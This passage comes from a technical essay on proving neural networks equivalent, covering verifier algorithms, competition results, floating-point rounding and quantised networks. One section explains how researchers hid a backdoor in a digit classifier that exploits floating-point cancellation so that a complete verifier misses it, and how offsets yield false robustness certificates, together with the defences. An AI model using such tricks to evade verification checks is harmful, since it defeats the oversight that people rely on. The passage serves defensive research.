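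One direction is simple. A checker can replace y = sigmoid(x) with the equation (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and tanh in a similar way, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to build logarithms out of neurons. For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x).

Logarithms then provide multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and multiplication provides the rest of what the proof requires. The term ln(1 + x) comes from NLReLU, a rarely used activation function. Without NLReLU the second direction is unproved, so verifying networks that use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh might be easier than Tarski's problem. Earlier work had already shown that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

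Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the algorithm in Tarski's problem exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reaches the same result with a different proof. The conjecture limits which algebraic equations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) still treated it as open. Even if the algorithm exists, it could be far too slow to use.

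Allowing a tolerance removes much of this difficulty. Bournez and colleagues consider a checker that must report a violation if some input brings the output within δ of a forbidden region, and must report no violation if no input brings it within 2δ. Either answer is acceptable in between, so the checker needs only enough digits to tell δ from 2δ. With this tolerance, verification is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and most other common choices. This suits ε-equivalence, which already allows small errors, but it can't establish strict equivalence.

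Existing tools may still be unable to use it. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that most solvers can't handle exponentials, so they approximated tanh with three line segments.

If a classifier uses softmax only at the end, a checker for Top-1 equivalence can leave it out, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use softmax inside their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The checker can't leave it out there, because attention uses the exact values and not just their order.

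Text also makes equivalence harder to decide because strings can have any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies simplified transformers that attend to one position at a time instead of averaging over many. Deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in their size and is believed to be much harder than problems in coNP. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention if their numbers can have any finite precision. Both results allow strings of any length, but a language model with a fixed context window accepts only finitely many inputs.

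### What should the network be equivalent to?

An equivalence checker compares two functions, so it needs a specification as well as the recovered module. For a recovered adder, "adds two binary words" defines that specification. To prove that a group of neurons detects deception, a researcher would also need a function that gives the right answer for every possible input, including jokes, half-truths, dialogue in novels and random strings of characters. Nobody has such a function, and a faster solver would not provide one.

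In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces the contrast back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1949 that a short program computes factorials. The proof was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi calls such a proof unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly. People train networks for these tasks because no such definition is available.

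The domain is often just as hard to define. For an image classifier, Eleftheriadis and colleagues define it as every possible combination of pixel values. Almost all of those are noise, and there is no correct answer to whether they show a cat. People care about photographs, but nobody knows how to describe the set of them with inequalities a solver could use.

A common reply is to use another network as the reference. Teuber and colleagues (2024) call equivalence comparatively easy to formalise because the old network already fixes an output for every input. This is useful when engineers have tested a large network thoroughly and want to replace it with a smaller or retrained one. But a proof of equivalence only shows that the new network behaves like the old one, including its mistakes. If nobody understands the old network, the proof doesn't help anyone understand the new one.

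Albarghouthi proposes proving properties that a correct network should have, without defining correctness in full. For example, a classifier should not change its answer when a few pixels change slightly, and a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right if another one approaches from the left. These statements are precise enough for a solver to check, and a violation can reveal a dangerous fault. But as with the decoder check in hardware, a network can satisfy them and still compute the wrong function, since a classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer.

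Some tasks do have a specification. For the network that learned modular addition, "the top class is a + b modulo p, for all a and b from 0 to p − 1" is a complete claim of Top-1 equivalence. With p = 100, there are only 10,000 pairs to check. Such tasks are good for testing methods, but nobody needs a neural network for most of them.

Researchers could also define a vague concept precisely and prove something about the definition. For example, they might define deception as any statement that contradicts a given list of facts. A checker could then, in principle, compare the neurons with this definition on every input. But the definition would count honest mistakes as deception, and it would miss statements that are literally true but meant to mislead.

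## How do neural network verifiers prove equivalence, and what stops them on large networks?

Given a reference network, a domain and a tolerance ε, a verifier can join the two networks, f and g, much as a miter joins two logic circuits. The joined network feeds the same input x to both and outputs f(x) − g(x). To prove ε-equivalence, the verifier must show that every output stays between −ε and ε on the whole domain. Subtraction adds only a layer of weights, so the joined network is an ordinary neural network, and any tool that can bound a network's outputs can check it.

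### Bounding the outputs

The simplest way to bound an output is interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works through the layers. To find the largest possible value of a neuron's weighted sum, it takes the top of the range for every input with a positive weight and the bottom for every input with a negative weight. For the smallest value it does the reverse. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with 0.

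Suppose the verifier has to prove the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x on [−1, 1]. The joined network outputs

d(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x,

which is 0 everywhere. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each ReLU and [−1, 1] for x, so it puts d between −2 and 2. This is true but useless. The calculation ignores the fact that all three terms depend on the same x, so it allows the first ReLU to be 1, which requires x = 1, while the last term uses x = −1.

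Better verifiers keep track of x by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. Let z be the input to a ReLU, and suppose it lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the verifier replaces it with a linear relaxation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

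The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the corner at 0 and stays below the graph for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, both ReLUs are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. To bound d from above, the verifier uses the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for ReLU(−x):

d(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of this bound on [−1, 1] is 1. With α = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is 1/2. The same calculation for the lower bound gives −1/2. The choice of slope therefore affects how tight the bounds are. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, optimises the slopes by gradient ascent.

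### Splitting into cases

No choice of slopes gets the bound below 1/2, so the verifier has to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is 0 or more, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so d = x − 0 − x = 0. If x is negative, the first is off and the second is on, so d = 0 − (−x) − x = 0. These two cases cover the whole domain, so they prove strict equivalence.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called branch and bound, in which the verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It repeats this for each subproblem until every bound is tight enough. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can compute an exact answer.

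With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k cases, but the verifier usually needs to check far fewer. The bound is often tight enough after a few splits, and fixing one neuron can make others stable. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 nodes for five image classifiers, whereas a full tree over 12 unstable neurons has 4,096 end points. They found that the bound nearly always improves with each split, so their method fixes several neurons at once and searches backwards if it has gone too far. This reduced the average time by 17–30% on 500 problems, which is helpful but small compared with the exponential growth in cases.

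The search is similar to SAT solving, and the verifier NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a SAT-solving technique. A learned clause might rule out all cases in which two particular neurons are both on. Other tools split the input box instead of the neurons, which works well if the network has few inputs. Many also follow the network's gradient towards a violation to look for a counterexample, which would make a proof attempt unnecessary.

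### Tracking the difference directly

A verifier loses information if it treats the joined network like any other. Let f and g both be ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts each output in [0, 1], so it can only bound their difference to [−1, 1]. Linear relaxation narrows this only to [−1/2, 1/2], because it lets each copy take any value between its own lower and upper linear bounds. The real difference is 0. The verifier could find this by splitting the ReLU into its active and inactive cases, but in a larger network it would have to split every unstable neuron.

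Differential verification bounds the difference itself at every layer. Suppose the values entering a layer are a in f and b in g, the weights are W and V, and the constants are p and q. The difference after the weighted sums is

(Wa + p) − (Vb + q) = W(a − b) + (W − V)b + (p − q).

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the others add the differences caused by unequal weights and constants. A ReLU cannot increase a difference, because |ReLU(s) − ReLU(t)| ≤ |s − t|. For two identical networks, every term is 0 in every layer.

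The direct method also works well when the weights are only close. In an example from *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025), compression rounds a weight of 1.24 to 1.2. If that weight belongs to a neuron whose only input is x in [−1, 1], computing a separate interval for each output shows only that their difference is between −1.2 and 1.24. The direct method finds that the two weighted sums differ by 0.04x, so the outputs differ by at most 0.04.

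The early tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tracked differences in this way. According to *SimCert* (2026), NeuroDiff is more precise because it uses linear relaxations for the difference. VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes, which write each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x is the unknown e₁, for instance, the zonotope for ReLU(x) is

1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4,

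where e₂ covers the gap between the ReLU and a straight line. A second copy of the neuron shares e₁ but needs its own e₃ for the gap. Subtracting the two leaves e₂/4 − e₃/4, which is again anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. VeryDiff therefore keeps a third zonotope for the difference, which starts at 0.

Each neuron in a matching pair can be on, off or unstable, which gives nine combinations. VeryDiff needs a new approximation of the difference in only three, when both neurons are unstable or when either one is unstable and the other is always on. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input box in half and tries again. The method is sound but doesn't guarantee an answer.

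On pruned copies of networks that classify handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN on the joined networks. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases when it tracked the difference between the two networks as when it did not. On collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the problems that both solved. For the digit networks, however, VeryDiff found only 62 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 110. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN has better attack methods.

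Later work builds on the same ideas. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the third zonotope to check robustness, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) concerns properties that relate several networks or several runs of one. MUC-G4 instead reuses the proof for the original network. It records small sets of neuron states that ruled out a violation in that network, then checks whether they still rule one out in the compressed network. This is possible because every neuron in the compressed network corresponds to one in the original.

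### Why the same method fails for Top-1 equivalence

Two networks with similar scores can still choose different classes wherever the top two scores are close, so a tight bound on the difference between their scores does little to prove Top-1 equivalence. In Teuber and colleagues' tests, tracking this difference slowed proofs of Top-1 equivalence. They argue that this limits differential verification in general, not just zonotopes.

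Their solution is to ask for less. δ-Top-1 equivalence requires g to choose the same class as f only where f's confidence, computed by softmax, is at least δ. If f gives class A a confidence of δ or more, its lead over every other class is at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 this is ln 9, or about 2.2. If tracking the difference shows that each of g's leads is within 0.3 of f's, then g's leads are all at least about 1.9, so g must also choose A.

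The verifier can use this inequality in place of softmax. With two classes, the inequality is equivalent to the softmax condition. With ten, a class can lead each of the other nine by 2.2 and still have a confidence of only 50%, so the verifier has to prove more than the property requires. The proof can therefore fail even when the property is true, but a successful proof is still valid.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. The domains were boxes sized in standard deviations of the data, much larger than the usual boxes around single inputs. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. For some networks, VeryDiff succeeded only with δ = 0.9999999, which guarantees very little.

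This type of equivalence seems more useful than Top-1 equivalence for a pruned classifier, because nobody expects a pruned network to agree with the original on every borderline input. But its usefulness depends on f's confidence being meaningful, because g has to give the same wrong answer wherever f is confidently wrong.

### The state of the art in 2026

An annual competition gives the best overall picture of current verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. Most properties concern a single network, such as whether a classifier's output stays the same when an image changes slightly. The results are still relevant to equivalence, because verifying a joined network requires the same methods. The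 competition also adopted a new query language, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), that lets one query refer to several networks.

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, when NeuralSAT and PyRAT came second and third. In 2026 second place went to a new tool, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created with the AI coding agent Claude Code in two months. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth.

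The main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and Vibecheck solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, produced 544 proofs. Much of the progress on harder problems therefore seems to come from splitting and related techniques. α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because people chose the problems to suit current tools. In several benchmarks they removed the easy cases, and in others almost every tool succeeded.

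The number of parameters turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
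| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network, VGG16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on it. It proved only that certain small changes to the pixels of one image don't change the answer. If a change is small enough, most neurons stay on or stay off, even in a large network. Such a proof covers a tiny part of the input space and doesn't show what VGG16 computes elsewhere.

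The transformers have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each. The benchmark's designers simplified them to make verification easier, and the simplified transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. They still account for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. However, the designers had removed the transformer problems that a basic method could prove, which left the harder ones.

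Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is doubtful. The designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would have been hard to catch. On other benchmarks, the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. A SAT solver can settle such doubts by producing a certificate that a small program can check. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition.

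Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. The Relusplitter benchmark takes a network and rewrites it into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. To see how this is possible, suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is always on and outputs z. But z also equals

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in the benchmark, which includes some of the original networks, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52. Likewise, a multiplier's architecture affects how hard it is to verify.

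### What blocks exact proof on large networks

Larger domains and looser bounds leave more neurons unstable. Even networks trained to be easier to certify can take too long to verify. When Kaulen tested six such networks with α,β-CROWN, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second limit. Widening one type of network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening another made no difference. Logic circuits can in principle have just as many cases to check, but an equivalence checker often avoids them by merging internal wires that are exactly equal, which is rarely possible with two trained networks.

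The number of cases a verifier must check can grow quickly with the number of inputs. If a network has only one input, a hidden layer of k neurons can switch at no more than k points, so there are at most k + 1 cases instead of 2^k. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit on the number of rounds its solver needs. The limit is a power of the network's size, with exponent (L + 1)n + 1 for L layers and n inputs. For a three-layer network, the exponent is 21 with five inputs and 3,137 with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, which makes the limit too large to be useful in practice.

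Having many inputs is less of a problem for verifying a logic circuit if each step of the proof involves only a few wires, as with the carries in an adder. In a fully connected layer, each neuron can depend on every neuron in the previous layer, so there is usually no small set of values at which to split the proof into smaller parts.

Relaxation errors can grow with depth. Suppose a value is always 0, but relaxation shows only that it lies between −1/2 and 1/2. If the next neuron adds 0.3, its input is always 0.3 and it is always on. But the verifier calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.8, so it treats the neuron as unstable and has to relax it too. Over many layers, these errors can make the bounds useless. Differential verification delays the problem, but Teuber and colleagues warn that its advantage may shrink as approximations accumulate or the two networks' weights differ more. The closest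 parallel in SAT sweeping is a false alarm, which the checker can eliminate by restoring the logic it left out.

An attention layer applies softmax and multiplies values that both depend on the input. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on xy still allow anything from −1 to 1 when x and y are both 0. Cutting both ranges in half reduces the largest error from 1 to 1/4, but no finite number of cuts makes it 0, whereas a single split makes a ReLU exact. Verifiers can still prove properties of attention layers if there is enough margin, but strict equivalence leaves none.

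Multiplication is also hard to verify in logic circuits, as with the 16-bit multipliers. But a circuit's inputs are bits, so the number of cases is finite, and algebra can often verify the whole multiplier without splitting the problem into cases.

VeryDiff compares networks layer by layer and works best when their weights are similar, as they can be when one network is a pruned or rounded copy of the other. Swapping two neurons in one network, along with their weights, makes the weight difference W − V large without changing the function. A program could try to undo such a swap, but separately trained networks may have no corresponding neurons at all. In that case, tracking the difference gains little over bounding each network separately.

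Checkers for logic circuits face the same obstacle when comparing two multipliers with different architectures. They can often prove each multiplier correct against the formula for multiplication instead, but most trained networks have no formula to check against.

When the internal points do match, verifiers can handle much larger networks. For example, *TrainVerify* checks stage by stage whether splitting a language model's training across many machines preserves the computation, according to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which itself compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. Related tools rewrite one computation into the other using rules such as (AB)C = A(BC). These rules hold for matrices with any entries, so the proof works for any weights and doesn't have to consider which neurons are on.

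## Does it help that a deployed network runs on digital arithmetic?

Verifiers mostly treat a network's weights and inputs as real numbers, but a deployed network is a program on a chip that takes in and puts out a finite number of bits. That seems to make it a logic circuit, so the methods for proving logic circuits equivalent might work on it.

Digital arithmetic helps in principle, but the circuit to be checked would be enormous. A synthesis program could turn every multiplication, addition and ReLU into gates, and a miter could compare the result with a second network. Some theoretical obstacles would also disappear. For example, exponentials would no longer raise Tarski's open problem, because a chip computes them to a fixed number of bits.

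### How big the circuit would be

If a network has only one input, a computer can test every possible value of that input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, trained small networks to approximate a polynomial between −2 and 3, then ran each network on all of the 32-bit numbers in that interval, about 2.15 billion. Two unrestricted 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, and testing them all would take 585 years, the same as for the 32-bit adder.

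Li and colleagues use a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has 784 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 52,544 weights. With 8 bits per pixel, the input has 6,272 bits, so there are about 10^1888 possible images.

If the weights and the values between layers also have 8 bits, each weight needs an 8-bit multiplier. A simple one has 64 AND gates for the partial products and 56 small adders to sum them, or roughly 320 gates in total. The multipliers for all the weights would need about 17 million gates, and summing their products would take about 7 million more. A miter of two such networks would have close to 50 million gates, while the industrial miters that the hybrid checker failed to solve had at most 25,000. Most networks use 32-bit numbers with 24 significant bits during training, and multiplying those bits alone would take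 about 170 million gates per network.

These figures overstate the difficulty in one way. Multipliers are hardest for SAT solvers when both inputs can vary, but here one input is a fixed weight. Multiplying x by 5, for instance, is the addition x + 4x. But a neuron in the first layer still adds 784 such terms, and two circuits that add them in different orders may share few intermediate sums, like two multipliers with different architectures. In a transformer's attention layers, both factors depend on the input, so those multipliers are as hard to check as any others.

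Manino and colleagues tested how well bit-exact checking works in practice. They wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property whose truth they had tried to establish beforehand. They ran eight general software verifiers on these programs, with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, incorrect answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. They averaged 6.6% on the one-input networks, even though a computer can check those exhaustively.

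One category encodes SAT formulas as ReLU networks. ESBMC, the best verifier that made no mistakes, solved only networks built from formulas with five or eight variables. An ordinary SAT solver would solve such a formula instantly, but the encoding replaces each Boolean variable with a 32-bit number and adds arithmetic that the verifier also has to analyze. ESBMC's results show no clear upward trend across versions. The 2024 version solved 162 of the 912 problems, the 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

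### Rounding, and why order matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. The 64-bit format, called double precision, keeps 53 significant bits. Just above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart. The sum 10^16 + 1 falls between two of them, and the computer rounds it to 10^16. As a result,

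(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

Rounding can break properties that are easy to prove for real numbers. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. Yet Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

Different programs and chips also add the same products in different orders, usually for speed. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran one network with five implementations of its convolutional layers, all available in the PyTorch library. The outputs already differed after the first layer. A file of weights therefore doesn't define a single function on bits, and running the same weights on two machines may not give strictly equivalent networks.

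This also limits what we can conclude from the proofs that compare implementations of large models using rules such as (AB)C = A(BC). The rule is exact for matrices of real numbers, but the computed results can differ slightly, and proving facts about them is much harder. Manino and colleagues cite a test in which software verifiers could not prove different matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent once the input arrays were larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

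### Certificates that turn out to be false

A property proved using real-number arithmetic may not hold for the program that actually runs. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be complete. MIPVerify translates a network into linear inequalities in which some variables must be integers, then passes them to a solver that itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

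They took 32 test images of handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs that MIPVerify had certified as robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. They dimmed each image until the certificate only just held, used the verifier to find the input closest to being a counterexample, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10^-7. They tested each image on five implementations and found a permitted change that altered the answer in 82 of the 320 cases. They deliberately searched for borderline images, so ordinary certificates fail much less often, but a single failure is enough to show that the verifier is unsound for these implementations.

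An attacker who can choose the weights can do much more damage. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a backdoor to a digit classifier. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, one neuron adds 10^17, −10^17 and 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which switches on extra neurons that change the prediction to the next digit. MIPVerify's solver rounds the 1 away, so the verifier concludes that the extra neurons never switch on.

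MIPVerify calculated that pixel changes of up to 0.1 could cause the modified network to make errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, but the correct figure for the modified network was 100%. Zombori and colleagues could also avoid suspicious-looking weights of 10^17 by forming them as products of much smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers.

They defend against this by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but 10^17 and −10^17 no longer cancel. About half the time, the switch then stays off permanently. In a test where it still worked, the verifier detected the problem on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues don't expect this defence to stop other numerical attacks.

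Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't guarantee that its proofs hold for the deployed network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. The certifier bounds how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. If this rate is at most L and the lead is larger than Lε, no change of size ε can alter the answer. This reasoning is valid for real numbers, but the network runs in 32-bit floating point.

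On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, far too small to matter. A search at the sizes people normally certify, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates occurred for changes of up to 9 × 10^-3, so rounding matters more for networks that run at low precision.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so much of the signal is lost to rounding. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. After making the same change to the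 other two classifiers, Murray refuted 204 and 370 certificates. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed some.

Rounding therefore seems unlikely to overturn a robustness proof for a normally trained network with comfortable margins. But it is a serious loophole if the network comes from an untrusted source, which could exploit it much as an untrusted factory could hide a rare trigger in a chip.

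Murray fixes this by bounding the rounding error over the whole region and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. The new certifier takes milliseconds per input, and the stricter requirement eliminates few certificates on the tested models, except on the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The certifier's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

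The same idea works for ε-equivalence. If two networks differ by at most ε in real arithmetic, and each program stays within δ of the network it implements, the programs differ by at most ε + 2δ. But proving two networks strictly equivalent over the real numbers guarantees only that their programs differ by at most 2δ.

### The competition's new rule for counterexamples

The organisers of the annual verification competition have to decide whether a claimed counterexample is real, and rounding makes this difficult. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly. Suppose a network outputs its input x, the domain is [0, 1], and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have to accept both it and another tool's correct proof.

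Ladner and colleagues report that for 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated domain. The organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample counts as correct and refutes any tool that claimed to have proved the property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to refute another tool.

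This is a sensible compromise, and Ladner and colleagues are open about its limits. The fixed program also rounds its results, and an input very close to the boundary could count as a counterexample on one machine but not on another. The rule makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but doesn't make them true of every implementation. It also tests only counterexamples, so a tool that proves a property over the real numbers gets credit unless someone finds an exact violation, even if the program that runs violates the property somewhere.

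### Networks that use whole numbers

If a network uses whole numbers, the order of addition no longer affects rounding. Integer addition is exact as long as the running total has enough bits, so every correct implementation gives the same output. Converting a trained network to low-precision integers is called quantisation, and it is common because it reduces the computing resources needed to run the network. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) mentions that Tesla designed its Autopilot hardware for 8-bit networks.

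Jia and Rinard point out that even floating-point hardware can give exact results. If every value is a multiple of s and every weight is a multiple of t, the correct sum of their products is a multiple of st. As long as the hardware's error is less than st/2, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of st recovers the correct sum.

Quantisation can turn an approximate match into an exact one, but it can also turn a small error into a whole step. If the weights in the earlier function 0.999·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) must be multiples of 1/128, 0.999 rounds to 1 and the network computes exactly x. A weight of 0.99 would round to 127/128 instead. If x is a whole number from 1 to 127 and the network rounds its result down, the output is then always x − 1.

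The steps are also what makes these networks awkward for ordinary verifiers. In the quantised layers that Henzinger and colleagues study, a neuron computes

y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, ⌊(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)/2^k⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The neuron adds up its inputs, drops the last k bits and limits the result to N bits. A ReLU has two straight pieces, but with N = 8 this function is a staircase of 256 flat pieces. Splitting on every piece would be hopeless, so Henzinger and colleagues translate the arithmetic into formulas about bits for an SMT solver. They fix bits whose values they can work out in advance, give each number only as many bits as it needs, and remove redundant logic. This made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than existing bit-exact methods.

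They also proved that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that this makes it harder than any problem in NP, the class that contains verification over the real numbers. The proof encodes formulas with many alternating "there exists" and "for all" steps, a longer version of the formulas for side inputs. It uses numbers that are 2^k bits wide, a width that takes only about k bits to write down.

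No real chip uses such enormous numbers. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved that the problem is NP-complete at fixed precision, as it is over the real numbers. They attribute the higher complexity in Henzinger and colleagues' result to a richer language for properties, which can refer to individual bits. But Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer's theorem covers that language too, so the enormous numbers must also matter.

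Fixed precision simplifies one part of equivalence checking, which is showing that two networks differ. A counterexample is a short string of bits that anyone can run through both networks, so it doesn't need a certificate listing which neurons are on.

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports that its method was much faster than Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks, on one property of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The paper presents its findings as contrary to the theory that quantised networks are harder to verify.

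### One bit per weight

A binarized network restricts its weights and the values passed between its layers to +1 and −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. If k of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. With no added constant, the neuron therefore outputs +1 when at least half of its inputs agree with their weights. For three inputs and three weights of +1, this means at least two inputs are +1. This is the adder's carry function, ab + bc + ca, as the BDD with four decision nodes proves exactly.

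The BDD of a single neuron stays manageable because it only has to track how many inputs so far have matched their weights. After i inputs there are at most i + 1 possible counts, so a neuron with 784 inputs needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 784 = 307,720 decision nodes, whatever the variable order. A second-layer neuron is harder because it depends on 64 first-layer neurons. Its diagram may have to track 64 counts at once, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

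The logic circuit shrinks too. With fixed weights, each multiplication becomes a wire or an inverter, and counting the agreements takes about one small adder per weight. The digit classifier would need roughly 260,000 gates instead of 24 million.

A SAT solver can take this circuit directly as input. Henzinger and colleagues describe earlier work that verified binarized networks "of decent size" in this way, and Jia and Rinard call such verification both sound and complete. Binarized networks are therefore the closest neural equivalent of a recovered netlist. Binarization usually reduces accuracy, and Henzinger and colleagues note that binarized networks are not very common in practice. An exact proof also needs a specification, which exists for the three-input neuron but not for a digit classifier.

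## Can an understood mechanism give a proof about all inputs?

For a few of the small networks with a complete specification, such as those that learned modular addition, researchers have also worked out how the network does the task. These networks are the closest neural equivalent to a recovered adder, where knowing how carries work makes the proof short. Understanding a network's mechanism may likewise let someone skip most of the cases that a general-purpose verifier must check.

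In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

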